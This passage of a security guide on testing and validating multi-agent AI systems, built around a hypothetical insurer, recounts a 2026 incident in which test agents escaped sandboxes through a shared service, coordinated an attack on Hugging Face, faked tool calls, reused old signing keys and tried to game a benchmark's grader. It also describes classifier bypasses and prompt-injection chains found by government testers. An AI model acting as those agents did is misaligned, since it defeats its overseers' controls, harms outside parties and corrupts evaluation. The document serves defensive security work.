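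This was one incident among early-2025 models. Tekofsky warns that events in the Village show what can happen, not how often, and reports that newer models fabricate less. But research has found similar behavior. Reid and colleagues cite work by Weng and others, who found a substantial tendency to conform across a range of leading models. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models or create new ones, and that these effects depend on group size but do not grow steadily with it.

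A committee therefore needs rules about what each agent sees. Reid and colleagues recommend blind voting, in which each agent answers before it sees the others' answers, and varying the order so that the same agent doesn't always speak first. If the insurer's second checker reads "the assessment agent has verified this invoice" before it starts, its approval is worth much less.

### Choosing and measuring layers

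The insurer should look first for layers that depend on different information. The same wording can mislead two guard models that read the same invoice, so a payment limit or a comparison with past repair prices would probably add more protection than a second guard model.

Each candidate layer should then face the same attacks as the existing ones, and so should a copy of the system with no safeguards. The insurer can ignore attacks that fail on the unprotected copy, since stopping them is no achievement. Suppose 1,000 test invoices do fool the unprotected copy. The guard model misses 100 of them, the price comparison misses 100, and 40 get past both. Independent layers would have let through about 10, and the correlation is:

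ρ = (0.04 − 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.33

The engineers could skip the correlation and simply report that the price comparison caught 60% of the invoices that the guard model missed, compared with 90% overall. The 60% measures what the insurer would gain by adding the price comparison to the guard model.

Testing each layer separately can identify layers that do nothing, but only an attack on the assembled system can show how safe it is. That test should use at least two kinds of attacker, because the guard model and the refusal prompt swapped ranks when Alotaibi and Ahmed changed the attacker. It also needs several runs, because every pair of safeguards appeared to be below the control after two runs on Llama-2, and the third run overturned that result.

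The graders need as much scrutiny as the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automatic grader sometimes declined to judge an answer, mostly when the attack had succeeded. Counting those cases as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most safeguards.

The insurer should also measure false alarms on the assembled system, for example in a shadow deployment, because testing each layer separately misses refusals that occur only when the layers run together.

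## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the validation of a whole system

Testing all the insurer's safeguards together still leaves out the servers, the credentials and the staff who respond to alerts. Security validation includes them because it gathers evidence that the system as a whole meets its security requirements. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had several controls in place, and its monitoring tools had raised alerts weeks earlier.

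### How isolated agents came to work together

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, according to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment intended to separate it from the internet and from other agents. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch them from a shared internal service.

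Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

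OpenAI isolated its agents on the assumption that an agent with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents could not reach them. But the agents shared a service that had its own connections. They could leave messages for one another using their ordinary access to this service, so the separation between them failed without a break-in. To reach the internet, they had to exploit security flaws, some of which neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about.

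Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring software worked, so that a false solution would pass. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the software to check how they had obtained each answer, but as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up that check.

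A test of one agent would have underestimated the danger. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. Reid and colleagues call this kind of blind spot the single-agent evaluation gap.

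The investigation also has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, read most of them. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out deception. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that an agent had faked, all apparently small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the two accounts may refer to different logs. Either way, the faked calls are another reason to deny the insurer's agents write access to its logs.

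### Who noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before Hugging Face announced the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account describes none |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym and to agents exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
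| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service with new restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

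Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The two companies connected their investigations when OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them.

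Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI partly agrees, accepting that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

The July repair is the most useful episode for anyone planning a validation. OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online early on July 6. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so a quick check that day might have suggested the repair had worked. But less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached the internet. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but agents could still use the shared service to get out.

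### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed the shared service from the research environment. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

In its longer-term plan, OpenAI assumes that an attacker may take over any one workload, service or machine. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, behind two sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. It is developing tools that use its own models to attack the environment regularly, because a series of small and apparently unrelated changes can create an unintended security gap.

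OpenAI now uses software to monitor the agents' reasoning as well as their actions in more of its research. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a tool that can halt every test of a given type at once.

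OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says the model that reviews risky actions in Codex, its programming product, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or repairs, so both claims rest on OpenAI's own tests, which it ran after it knew what to look for. Better detection alone would not have been enough in June, when the alert worked but the test continued. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change, if staff follow it when a pause would be disruptive.

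### What government testers found in 2025

Ten months before the breach, OpenAI and Anthropic each described tests of their products by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers had unusually good access and were looking for faults the companies could repair.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two conventional security flaws and at first considered both useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business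 day.

A software team reviewing only the two flaws might have given them low priority, and an AI team might have judged the prompt injection harmless because of the software protections. CAISI found the danger because its team included both software and AI experts and kept working on flaws it had at first dismissed.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off selected safeguards so the testers could examine others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Its end-to-end tests were especially valuable because they revealed product settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI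 doesn't say how long the repairs took, but the two teams met roughly once a week while OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its constitutional classifiers, models with and without protection, design documents and the classifiers' scores. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the text, a weakness Anthropic then fixed. After testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, the company redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking only that technique. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took.

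These accounts probably flatter the companies that wrote them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm that the work took place but refer readers to the companies for the findings. The cooperation is voluntary, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before its release. UK AISI could still test the model after release, but any faults it found would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

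The institutes tested products and their safeguards, whereas the breach began in an internal research environment where OpenAI had deliberately turned some safeguards off. The insurer has a similar environment, the copy of its claims system on which it runs test attacks. That copy cannot make payments, but if it holds working passwords or can send email, a test could still harm somebody outside the company. The insurer should validate that the copy is isolated before running any attacks on it.

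### Why good components can make a bad system

Components can also combine badly without an attack. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested three models in sequence on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question while able to see the planner's answer, and a critic gave the final answer. In the simple version, each model passed its output directly to the next, while the other version used structured handoffs.

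Working alone on 127 programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.2% correctly, GPT-4o 69.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 53.5%. The results for sequences of these models depended heavily on their order and on the handoffs between them.

| Planner, executor, critic | Simple handoffs | Structured handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 71.7% | 99.2% |
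| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 71.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 61.4% | 97.6% |

The first two rows contain the same three models. Testing each model alone would have given the same three scores for both sequences, with no way to predict that one would get about 35 more questions wrong. With simple handoffs, the weaker critic apparently replaced many of Gemini's correct answers with its own mistakes.

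Structured handoffs removed nearly all of this loss, but the result may not generalise. On 283 logic questions, the handoffs changed accuracy by less than four percentage points in every sequence. On a third set, made up of exam questions, two of the eight sequences did slightly worse with structured handoffs. The improvement for three copies of Claude is also suspiciously large, since Claude alone got only about half of the programming questions right. Some of the original errors may have come from badly formatted answers rather than bad reasoning.

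Reid and colleagues cite this study's finding about flawed plans, but the programming results with simple handoffs don't fit it, because a weak planner did no harm when the critic was strong. The way Barrak assigns blame may partly explain the mismatch. If all three models get a question wrong, he holds the planner responsible, even if the question was too hard for any of them. An insurer should therefore measure its own sequence before deciding which agent to improve.

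Barrak's method of measurement is easy to copy. It records the answer after each step and counts repairs, where a model corrects an earlier mistake, and harms, where it spoils a correct answer. Suppose the triage agent passes on the right amount for 180 of 200 test claims. If the assessment agent repairs five of the wrong amounts and spoils 12 of the right ones, the number of correct amounts falls:

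180 + 5 − 12 = 173

In this system, an assessment agent that catches a quarter of the errors it receives makes the results worse, even though it might look useful in a component test.

### A validation sequence for the insurer

The insurer can test its system in six stages, starting with the cheapest. It should write down the pass marks before it sees any results, because a team that wants to launch may otherwise decide that whatever it measured is acceptable.

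| Test | Evidence that counts as a pass | Changes that require a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Each component | The guard model meets preset limits for attack success and false alarms; the payment system refuses every forbidden payment | A new model version, prompt, threshold or payment rule |
| Each handoff | Software rejects every incomplete, forged or repeated message; no step spoils more correct amounts than it repairs | A new field or message format, or a change to either agent |
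| Isolation between agents | Test markers travel only through permitted handoffs; no agent reaches a forbidden address, even with one control switched off | A new or updated shared service, credential or network rule |
| One agent compromised | Losses stay below a preset limit, and no other agent exceeds its authority | A new tool, permission or connection between agents |
| Complete task under attack | No fraudulent payment in a preset number of varied attempts; enough honest claims still finish correctly | Any change listed above, or a new way to submit claims |
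| Shutdown and recovery | Staff stop every agent within a preset time; old credentials fail; the restored system passes the isolation test | New on-call staff, a new supplier or a change to the backups |

The component tests include the guardrail tests described earlier. The insurer should also run the intake model on closed claims for which staff already know the correct dates and amounts. To test the handoffs, it can use the same claims to count repairs and harms, then send each agent faulty messages and requests that fail the identity checks.

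#### Isolation between agents

The engineers should begin by listing everything that two or more agents can reach, such as the document store, shared memory, the log server and any service that downloads software. An architecture diagram may show the triage and assessment agents as separate boxes even if both can write to the same folder. For each shared service, the engineers need to know whether one agent can leave something there that another can read, and whether the service can contact outside computers on an agent's behalf.

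They can test the first possibility by putting a unique, harmless marker in each agent's environment and searching for it everywhere else. If the triage agent's marker turns up in the assessment agent's working files without having passed through the permitted form, the agents are not isolated. The insurer can test the second by setting up its own outside server and having testers try to contact it from each agent's environment, directly and through the shared services. Each attempt should fail and trigger an alert.

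These tests only find routes that the testers think of, and OpenAI's agents used flaws that OpenAI did not know existed. The insurer should therefore also assume that one control has already failed and test whether another still protects the system, since buying several products does not guarantee a second layer. Its engineers could switch off the sandbox's network rules on the test copy and check that the outer firewall still blocks the connection, then restore the rules and test them with the firewall off. They should also give a tester full control of each shared service and see what else the tester can reach.

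Much of this can run automatically every night. A nightly run would catch changes that nobody thought to report as relevant to security.

#### One agent deliberately compromised

In this test, the tester replaces one agent with a program they control and gives it the agent's real keys and permissions. Testers should repeat this for every agent, including any that check the others. Safin and colleagues did this on a small scale when they forged their validator's approval. The aim is to measure the greatest harm the agent could do, so the tester doesn't have to show how an attacker would take control of it.

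Limits that look safe individually can add up to a large loss. Suppose the insurer opens 40 claims an hour and the compromised assessment agent pays $450 on each, within the $500 limit and to the account on the policy. If nobody notices for three hours, the insurer pays out:

40 × 3 × $450 = $54,000

Most of the money would go to genuine customers, but getting it back would be slow and unpopular. If honest automatic payments normally total about $6,000 an hour, the insurer could set the payment system to freeze once all automatic payments reach $9,000 in any hour. The compromised agent would reach that limit in half an hour.

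The tester should also have the compromised agent ask the other agents for help, because most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined an attack that others had started. At the insurer, the other agents should not act on a request to share a password or look up an unrelated claim, even if it is polite, plausible and correctly signed.

#### The complete task under attack

Here the testers submit claims by email, as a customer would, with all the safeguards running. They should compare what the system finally pays with the correct outcome for each claim. Reid and colleagues warn of a "task verification gap", in which every agent completes its own part but nobody checks the result against the original task, as with the roofer's inflated invoice.

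The testers should get the kind of access that CAISI and UK AISI had, including the design documents, the guard model's scores and versions of the system with some safeguards off. They should also receive a list of every flaw that earlier stages found and dismissed as harmless, and try to combine those flaws. For example, a field that accepts overlong text and an error message that reveals a claim number may each be trivial but could be useful to an attacker together. The team would also benefit from at least one tester who knows conventional software security and one who knows language models.

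Testers need to try attacks on each route into and out of the system, because the faults that UK AISI found in OpenAI's product settings let content bypass moderation entirely. If customers can also upload invoices through a website, a perfect result in the email tests doesn't show whether the upload page is secure.

#### Shutdown and recovery

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account. The insurer should time its own staff's response with an unannounced drill, preferably on a weekend. A tester triggers a harmless simulated compromise, and an observer records when the alert arrives, when somebody decides to act and when the last agent stops.

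The time between the alert and the decision may be the hardest to shorten. The insurer can adopt a rule like OpenAI's new one, under which the person on call stops the system unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. That person needs the authority to stop it without first calling a director, and the claims department needs a way to process urgent claims by hand while the system is down.

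Credentials may also keep working after the agents are stopped. OpenAI found that agents in a later test recovered signing keys left over from the earlier attack and used them to become administrators again. After the drill, the insurer should replace every key and password the compromised agent could have read, and check that the old ones no longer work. It should restore the agents' memory and the document store from a copy made before the compromise, then repeat the isolation tests before reconnecting anything.

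The drill should also test whether the insurer can cancel payments in time. A one-day hold on automatic payments helps only if staff discover the problem within a day, and OpenAI took until July 20 to connect its agents with an attack that had begun on July 11. For payments that have already gone out, staff need to practise finding every claim the compromised agent touched and asking the bank to return the money.

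## How the practices fit NIST's and ETSI's life-cycle standards

The insurer now has a threat table, tests for its guard model and a six-stage validation sequence. It also has to decide when staff should do this work, who is responsible and which records to keep. Life-cycle standards help because they set security tasks for each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. NIST has one for all kinds of software and has adapted it for AI. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has one that covers only AI.

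### NIST's framework and its AI profile

NIST released the current version of its framework in February 2022. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, divide secure development into four groups of practices:

- *Prepare the Organization* (PO) covers staff, tools and development environments. At the insurer, this includes deciding who may approve a new guard model.
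- *Protect Software* (PS) covers preventing tampering and keeping a record of each release.
- *Produce Well-Secured Software* (PW) covers design, threat modelling, programming and testing.
- *Respond to Vulnerabilities* (RV) covers finding and fixing flaws after release, and working out what caused them.

Each task has a code, such as PW.8.2 for designing and running tests. The tasks describe results and let the organization choose its methods. An insurer that follows PW.8.2 tests its software and records the problems it finds, but must choose the number of attacks and the pass mark itself.

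*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a profile published as SP 800-218A, adapts the framework for AI and adds six tasks. One is to monitor development environments for suspicious behaviour. The other five concern training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For example, developers should check training data for signs of poisoning and record where it came from. An insurer that rents all its models has no weights to protect, but these five tasks would apply if it trained its own guard model on generated invoices.

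The advice Booth and colleagues add to existing tasks is more useful to the insurer. They recommend testing any acquired model before use (PW.4.4), logging and checking all inputs and outputs (PW.5.1), and deciding in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version (RV.2.2). They also suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means, for which the insurer would need its manual claims process.

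In threat modelling, Booth and colleagues advise developers to consider checking that no AI model makes significant security decisions without a human involved. This advice is hard to follow with a guard model. One that screens 10,000 emails a day makes such decisions, and nobody could read all the emails first. The insurer can meet the purpose of the advice by ensuring that no payment depends on the guard model alone. The insurer's payment limits are set in ordinary code, and a claims manager approves the larger sums.

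Booth and colleagues rate each task in the profile as high, medium or low priority and expect organisations to leave out whatever doesn't apply. The profile excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, although some of its advice, such as monitoring inputs and outputs, clearly helps there too.

NIST is revising the main framework. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) proposes two new practices, one on improving security processes over time (PO.6) and one on reliable software updates (PS.4). Public comments closed on January 30, 2026, and version 1.1 was still the latest final version in May.

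### ETSI's standard, stage by stage

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) builds on a UK government code of practice and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the UK code. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025 and the full European Standard that December. National standards bodies then had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

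The standard has 13 principles, each with several numbered provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counts 72 items to track in the April version. ETSI assigns the work to roles, and one organisation can hold several roles. The insurer built the claims system and runs it, so it is both a developer and a system operator. Its model suppliers are also developers, and the staff who control the document store are data custodians.

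In the *design* stage, the insurer has to train its staff, analyse threats and assess the risks of any outside component. It must also give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems (least privilege, 5.1.2-6). If it relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, it has to build technical measures that support the overseer, such as showing the claims manager the original invoice (5.1.4-3).

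*Development* has the most provisions. The insurer must keep an inventory of its assets and the connections between them, separate its development environments, and create and test incident and recovery plans. It must also rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use, so it can't rely on the supplier's published scores. The whole system must undergo a security assessment before release.

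In the *deployment* stage, the insurer mainly has to tell users how it will use and store their data, and to explain the system's limitations and likely failures. During *maintenance*, it installs security updates and monitors the system's behaviour. At *end of life*, it securely deletes the relevant data and configuration details.

ETSI distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and some important practices are only recommendations. System operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends analysing the logs, so an insurer could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading them. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers and running a new security test after a major update.

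ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard from 2023, describes the processes in an AI system's whole life cycle, and security is one of its many concerns. It adapts processes that engineers already use for other systems and software. ETSI instead links its five stages to ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms and concepts.

### Where each practice fits

The table lists the clauses that an auditor would want to connect to the insurer's practices. "None" means that the document has no clause on the practice itself, and the nearest related clause follows.

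| Practice | Stage | NIST framework and AI profile | ETSI standard | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Design | PW.1.1 | 5.1.3-1 | The threat table, with dates and reasons for each revision |
| Model inventory | Development | PS.3.1 and PS.3.2 | 5.2.1-1 | Every model's version, supplier and connections to other parts |
| Agent identity | Design | None; PW.1.3 covers identity management in general | None; 5.1.2-6 covers permissions | The agent registry, and logs of forged requests that the software refused |
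| Separation of running agents | Design | None; PO.5.1 covers development environments | None; 5.2.2-3 covers development environments | Results of the marker tests, including those with one control switched off |
| Guardrail tests | Development | None; PW.8.1 and PW.8.2 cover testing in general | None; 5.2.5-1 covers security testing in general | Attack success and false alarm rates, the test attacks and the preset limits |
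| System validation | Before release | PW.8.1 and PW.8.2, in part | 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2 | Results from all six stages, including failures and repairs |
| Monitoring | Maintenance | RV.1.1 | 5.4.2-1 to 5.4.2-4 | Sample alerts, with the time and reason for each response |
| Retirement | End of life | None; RV.2.2 covers when to stop using a model | 5.5.1-2 | Deletion records and proof that old credentials fail |

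Booth and colleagues recommend using guardrails throughout development, and ETSI recommends documenting them. But neither document explains how to measure whether a guardrail works, so an auditor could accept a guard model tested only against a public set of old attacks.

The gap for agent identity is harder to fill by reading the standards broadly. ETSI requires tools to "track, authenticate" and secure assets (5.2.1-2), which could include agents, but in context "authenticate" seems to mean checking that a model or dataset is genuine. An insurer could check every model this way and still be unable to tell which agent sent a payment request.

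Even a matching clause may not mention the insurer's main threat, indirect prompt injection. ETSI names it in its introduction, but the examples in its provision on threat modelling are data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about training data. The examples are not a complete list, and the insurer's threat table already goes further. But a team that worked only from the examples might spend its time on training data it doesn't have and miss the threat from the roofer's invoice.

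OWASP's lists can supply some of this detail. Booth and colleagues link many of NIST's tasks to OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications, and they link threat modelling to all ten risks on it. They wrote before OWASP published its list for agents, so their links don't cover forged messages between agents or cascading failures. The insurer could add those links to its own threat table. The draft of version 1.2 also refers to OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a set of testable requirements for ordinary web applications. This standard would suit the website where customers upload invoices, but a tester would still need the validation sequence for the agents behind it.

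### Replacing the guard model

A single change can involve most of these clauses. For example, a supplier might offer the insurer a new guard model that catches more attacks, reads text in photographs and transcribes speech.

#### Checking the supplier and the model

The insurer first has to assess the supplier and the risks of the new component (5.1.2-4 and 5.1.2-7). It should ask about the sources of the training data, the model's intended use and its known failures, all of which ETSI recommends that developers document. Under PO.1.3, the insurer should also give the supplier its own security requirements, which could include notice before any update to a rented model.

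If the insurer runs the model on its own servers, it can scan the model file for malicious code and check the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It can do neither with a model it rents over the internet, so it has to rely on the contract and its own tests.

#### Updating the threat model

The insurer then revises its threat table because the new model, unlike the old one, handles photos. An attacker might hide an instruction in a photo of a damaged roof. ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk of functions they don't need (5.1.3-1.2). The insurer accepts no voice messages, so it should switch off transcription.

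#### Testing the component and the system

At this point, ETSI requires the insurer to rerun evaluations on the new model, and in NIST's standard, Booth and colleagues recommend thorough testing of acquired models. The insurer has to choose a new threshold before comparing the two guard models, because the same score can mean different things in different models.

A better guard model can still make the whole system worse. Of the 1,000 hostile invoices in the earlier example, the old guard model missed 100, and the price comparison caught 60 of those. Suppose the new guard model misses only 60, but the price comparison catches just 15 of them:

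old system: 100 − 60 = 40 successful attacks

new system: 60 − 15 = 45 successful attacks

The old guard model mostly missed inflated prices, which the price comparison caught well. The new one mostly misses false dates of damage, which the price comparison does not check. An insurer that tested only the guard model would approve the change because its miss rate fell from 10% to 6%. Both standards call for testing beyond single components. NIST's PW.8.1 includes integration testing, and ETSI's 5.2.5-1 covers whole systems. But neither requires comparing the old and new systems on the same attacks, so the insurer should add that comparison to its own procedure.

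#### Releasing the new model in stages

In the draft of version 1.2, Booth and colleagues recommend releasing updates in stages, with a reliable way to undo them. Their advice is for companies that send updates to customers, but it also works inside one company. After a shadow deployment, the insurer could let the new guard model screen a random 5% of emails, about 7,000 over two weeks. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it will hold back about 70 legitimate emails, which is enough to notice a serious problem.

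The trial would show very little about missed attacks. If ten of the 10,000 daily emails are hostile, the new model would receive about seven hostile emails in two weeks. A model that missed 30% of attacks would still have about an 8% chance of catching all seven (0.7⁷). The insurer therefore needs the earlier attack tests as well as the trial.

Before the trial starts, the insurer should write down what would make it return to the old model, as Booth and colleagues recommend for AI models generally. Triggers could include a false alarm rate above 2% or a single fraudulent payment. Returning to the old model also means restoring its threshold and prompt. The draft includes protection against unauthorised rollbacks, because an attacker who could restore the old model would also restore its weaknesses.

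ETSI requires system operators to tell end-users about a planned model update in advance (5.2.3-4). The claims staff need to know because the update will change which emails are quarantined. Customers who use the system are also end-users, but the insurer can tell them it is updating its screening without describing what the new model checks for.

#### Retiring the old model

Keeping the old model for a possible rollback conflicts with deleting it at the end of its life. The insurer could set a deletion date, perhaps three months after the full release, and restrict access to the old model until then. On that date it would delete the model and its configuration, and have the data custodians confirm which emails the supplier still holds. It should keep the test results and decision logs, since investigators may need them for a disputed claim.

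ETSI doesn't mention credentials in its provisions on disposal. The insurer should revoke the old guard model's keys anyway, because OpenAI's agents showed what can happen when old signing keys still work.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for agents

Since 2025, NIST has planned more detailed guidance on agents that would build on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for organisations. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, that NIST adapts from a standard set. An overlay for agents could give an insurer specific instructions for applying a general identity control to agents that call one another.

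NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI development. The project page's only draft material is an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026. Predictive AI includes models that estimate things like the chance that a claim is fraudulent. The outline could help with one component of the insurer's system, but the handoffs between agents fall under the multi-agent overlay, for which NIST has not posted a draft.

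On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of September 29 directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not alter earlier documents, so an auditor may see both names for the same work. The planned uses and the available draft have not changed.

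### Do interacting models need their own standard?

NIST plans to build the overlays from existing resources, reflecting the view that AI security belongs within existing standards. The six agencies similarly advise securing agents within existing security programmes. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two organisations that promote good security practice, expanded a guide based on NIST's framework to cover more about AI. SAFECode's director, Steve Lipner, stresses the need to maintain proven engineering practices. With this approach, the insurer does not need a second set of auditors and procedures for a system that also has ordinary servers, passwords and databases.

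The incidents provide some support for this view, because several of the worst failures involved ordinary software security. An engineer could have found the problems behind two of them without a new theory of AI. ServiceNow's agents could recruit one another because of default settings, and Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms because of a setting meant for internal use. NIST's general framework already calls for secure default settings (PW.9.1), and Booth and colleagues saw no need to add anything for AI.

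NIST only partly deserves the criticism that these standards assume fairly predictable components and barely cover interactions between models. Booth and colleagues describe AI development as "more of an art than an exact science" and warn that AI blurs the boundary between code and data, which is the weakness behind prompt injection. In the draft of version 1.2, they also count incorrect trust assumptions as vulnerabilities, which would include an assessment agent that accepts the triage agent's output without checking it.

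ETSI wrote a separate standard, which Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes as treating AI as a distinct category of technology. But ETSI still regards AI security as part of cybersecurity and relies on normal processes for supply chains and incidents. Its standard also has no clauses on interacting models. It includes a provision on permissions for an AI system that deals with other systems, but none on one agent delegating work to another inside the system.

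The critics are right about that gap. In Barrak's experiment, the same three models did much better in one order than in another. An insurer could test and document all three models as both standards ask and still choose the worse order. It would find the mistake only if it chose to compare different orders when testing the whole system.

The Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly support either side. The draft of version 1.2 suggests restricting connections to development environments and minimising their internet access. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet, so a quick review might have found nothing wrong. The draft also suggests regularly auditing the trust relationships between components. A careful audit might well have led a reviewer to ask what the shared package service could reach and whether agents could leave messages there, but only if the reviewer already suspected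 that agents might cooperate.

In practice, the insurer should use the existing standards for the schedule, responsibilities and records, and add its own requirements for agent identity, separation and handoffs. It could number these additions in the same way, so that an auditor checks them with the rest. If NIST publishes its multi-agent overlay, the insurer can replace its own wording with NIST's without rebuilding the process.

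### Does compliance reduce breaches?

Neither NIST's AI profile nor ETSI's standard reports how much its practices reduce breaches. NIST says only that the practices "should help" developers release software with fewer vulnerabilities and limit the harm from those that remain. That is plausible, since testing finds bugs and an inventory helps staff locate a faulty component, but it describes what the framework is meant to do. CIS and SAFECode want organisations to go beyond checklists and demonstrate security through measurable evidence. The evidence they describe includes development records, which mainly show that a company follows the practices.

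A study of actual breaches would need a lot of companies. Suppose 2% of companies suffer a serious breach through an AI system each year, and compliance halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many companies in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The comparison could mislead even with that many. Companies that adopt a standard early probably have larger security teams, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. They may also keep better logs and discover breaches that other companies never notice, which would make it look less effective. ETSI's full standard dates only from December 2025, so there has been little time to observe its effects.

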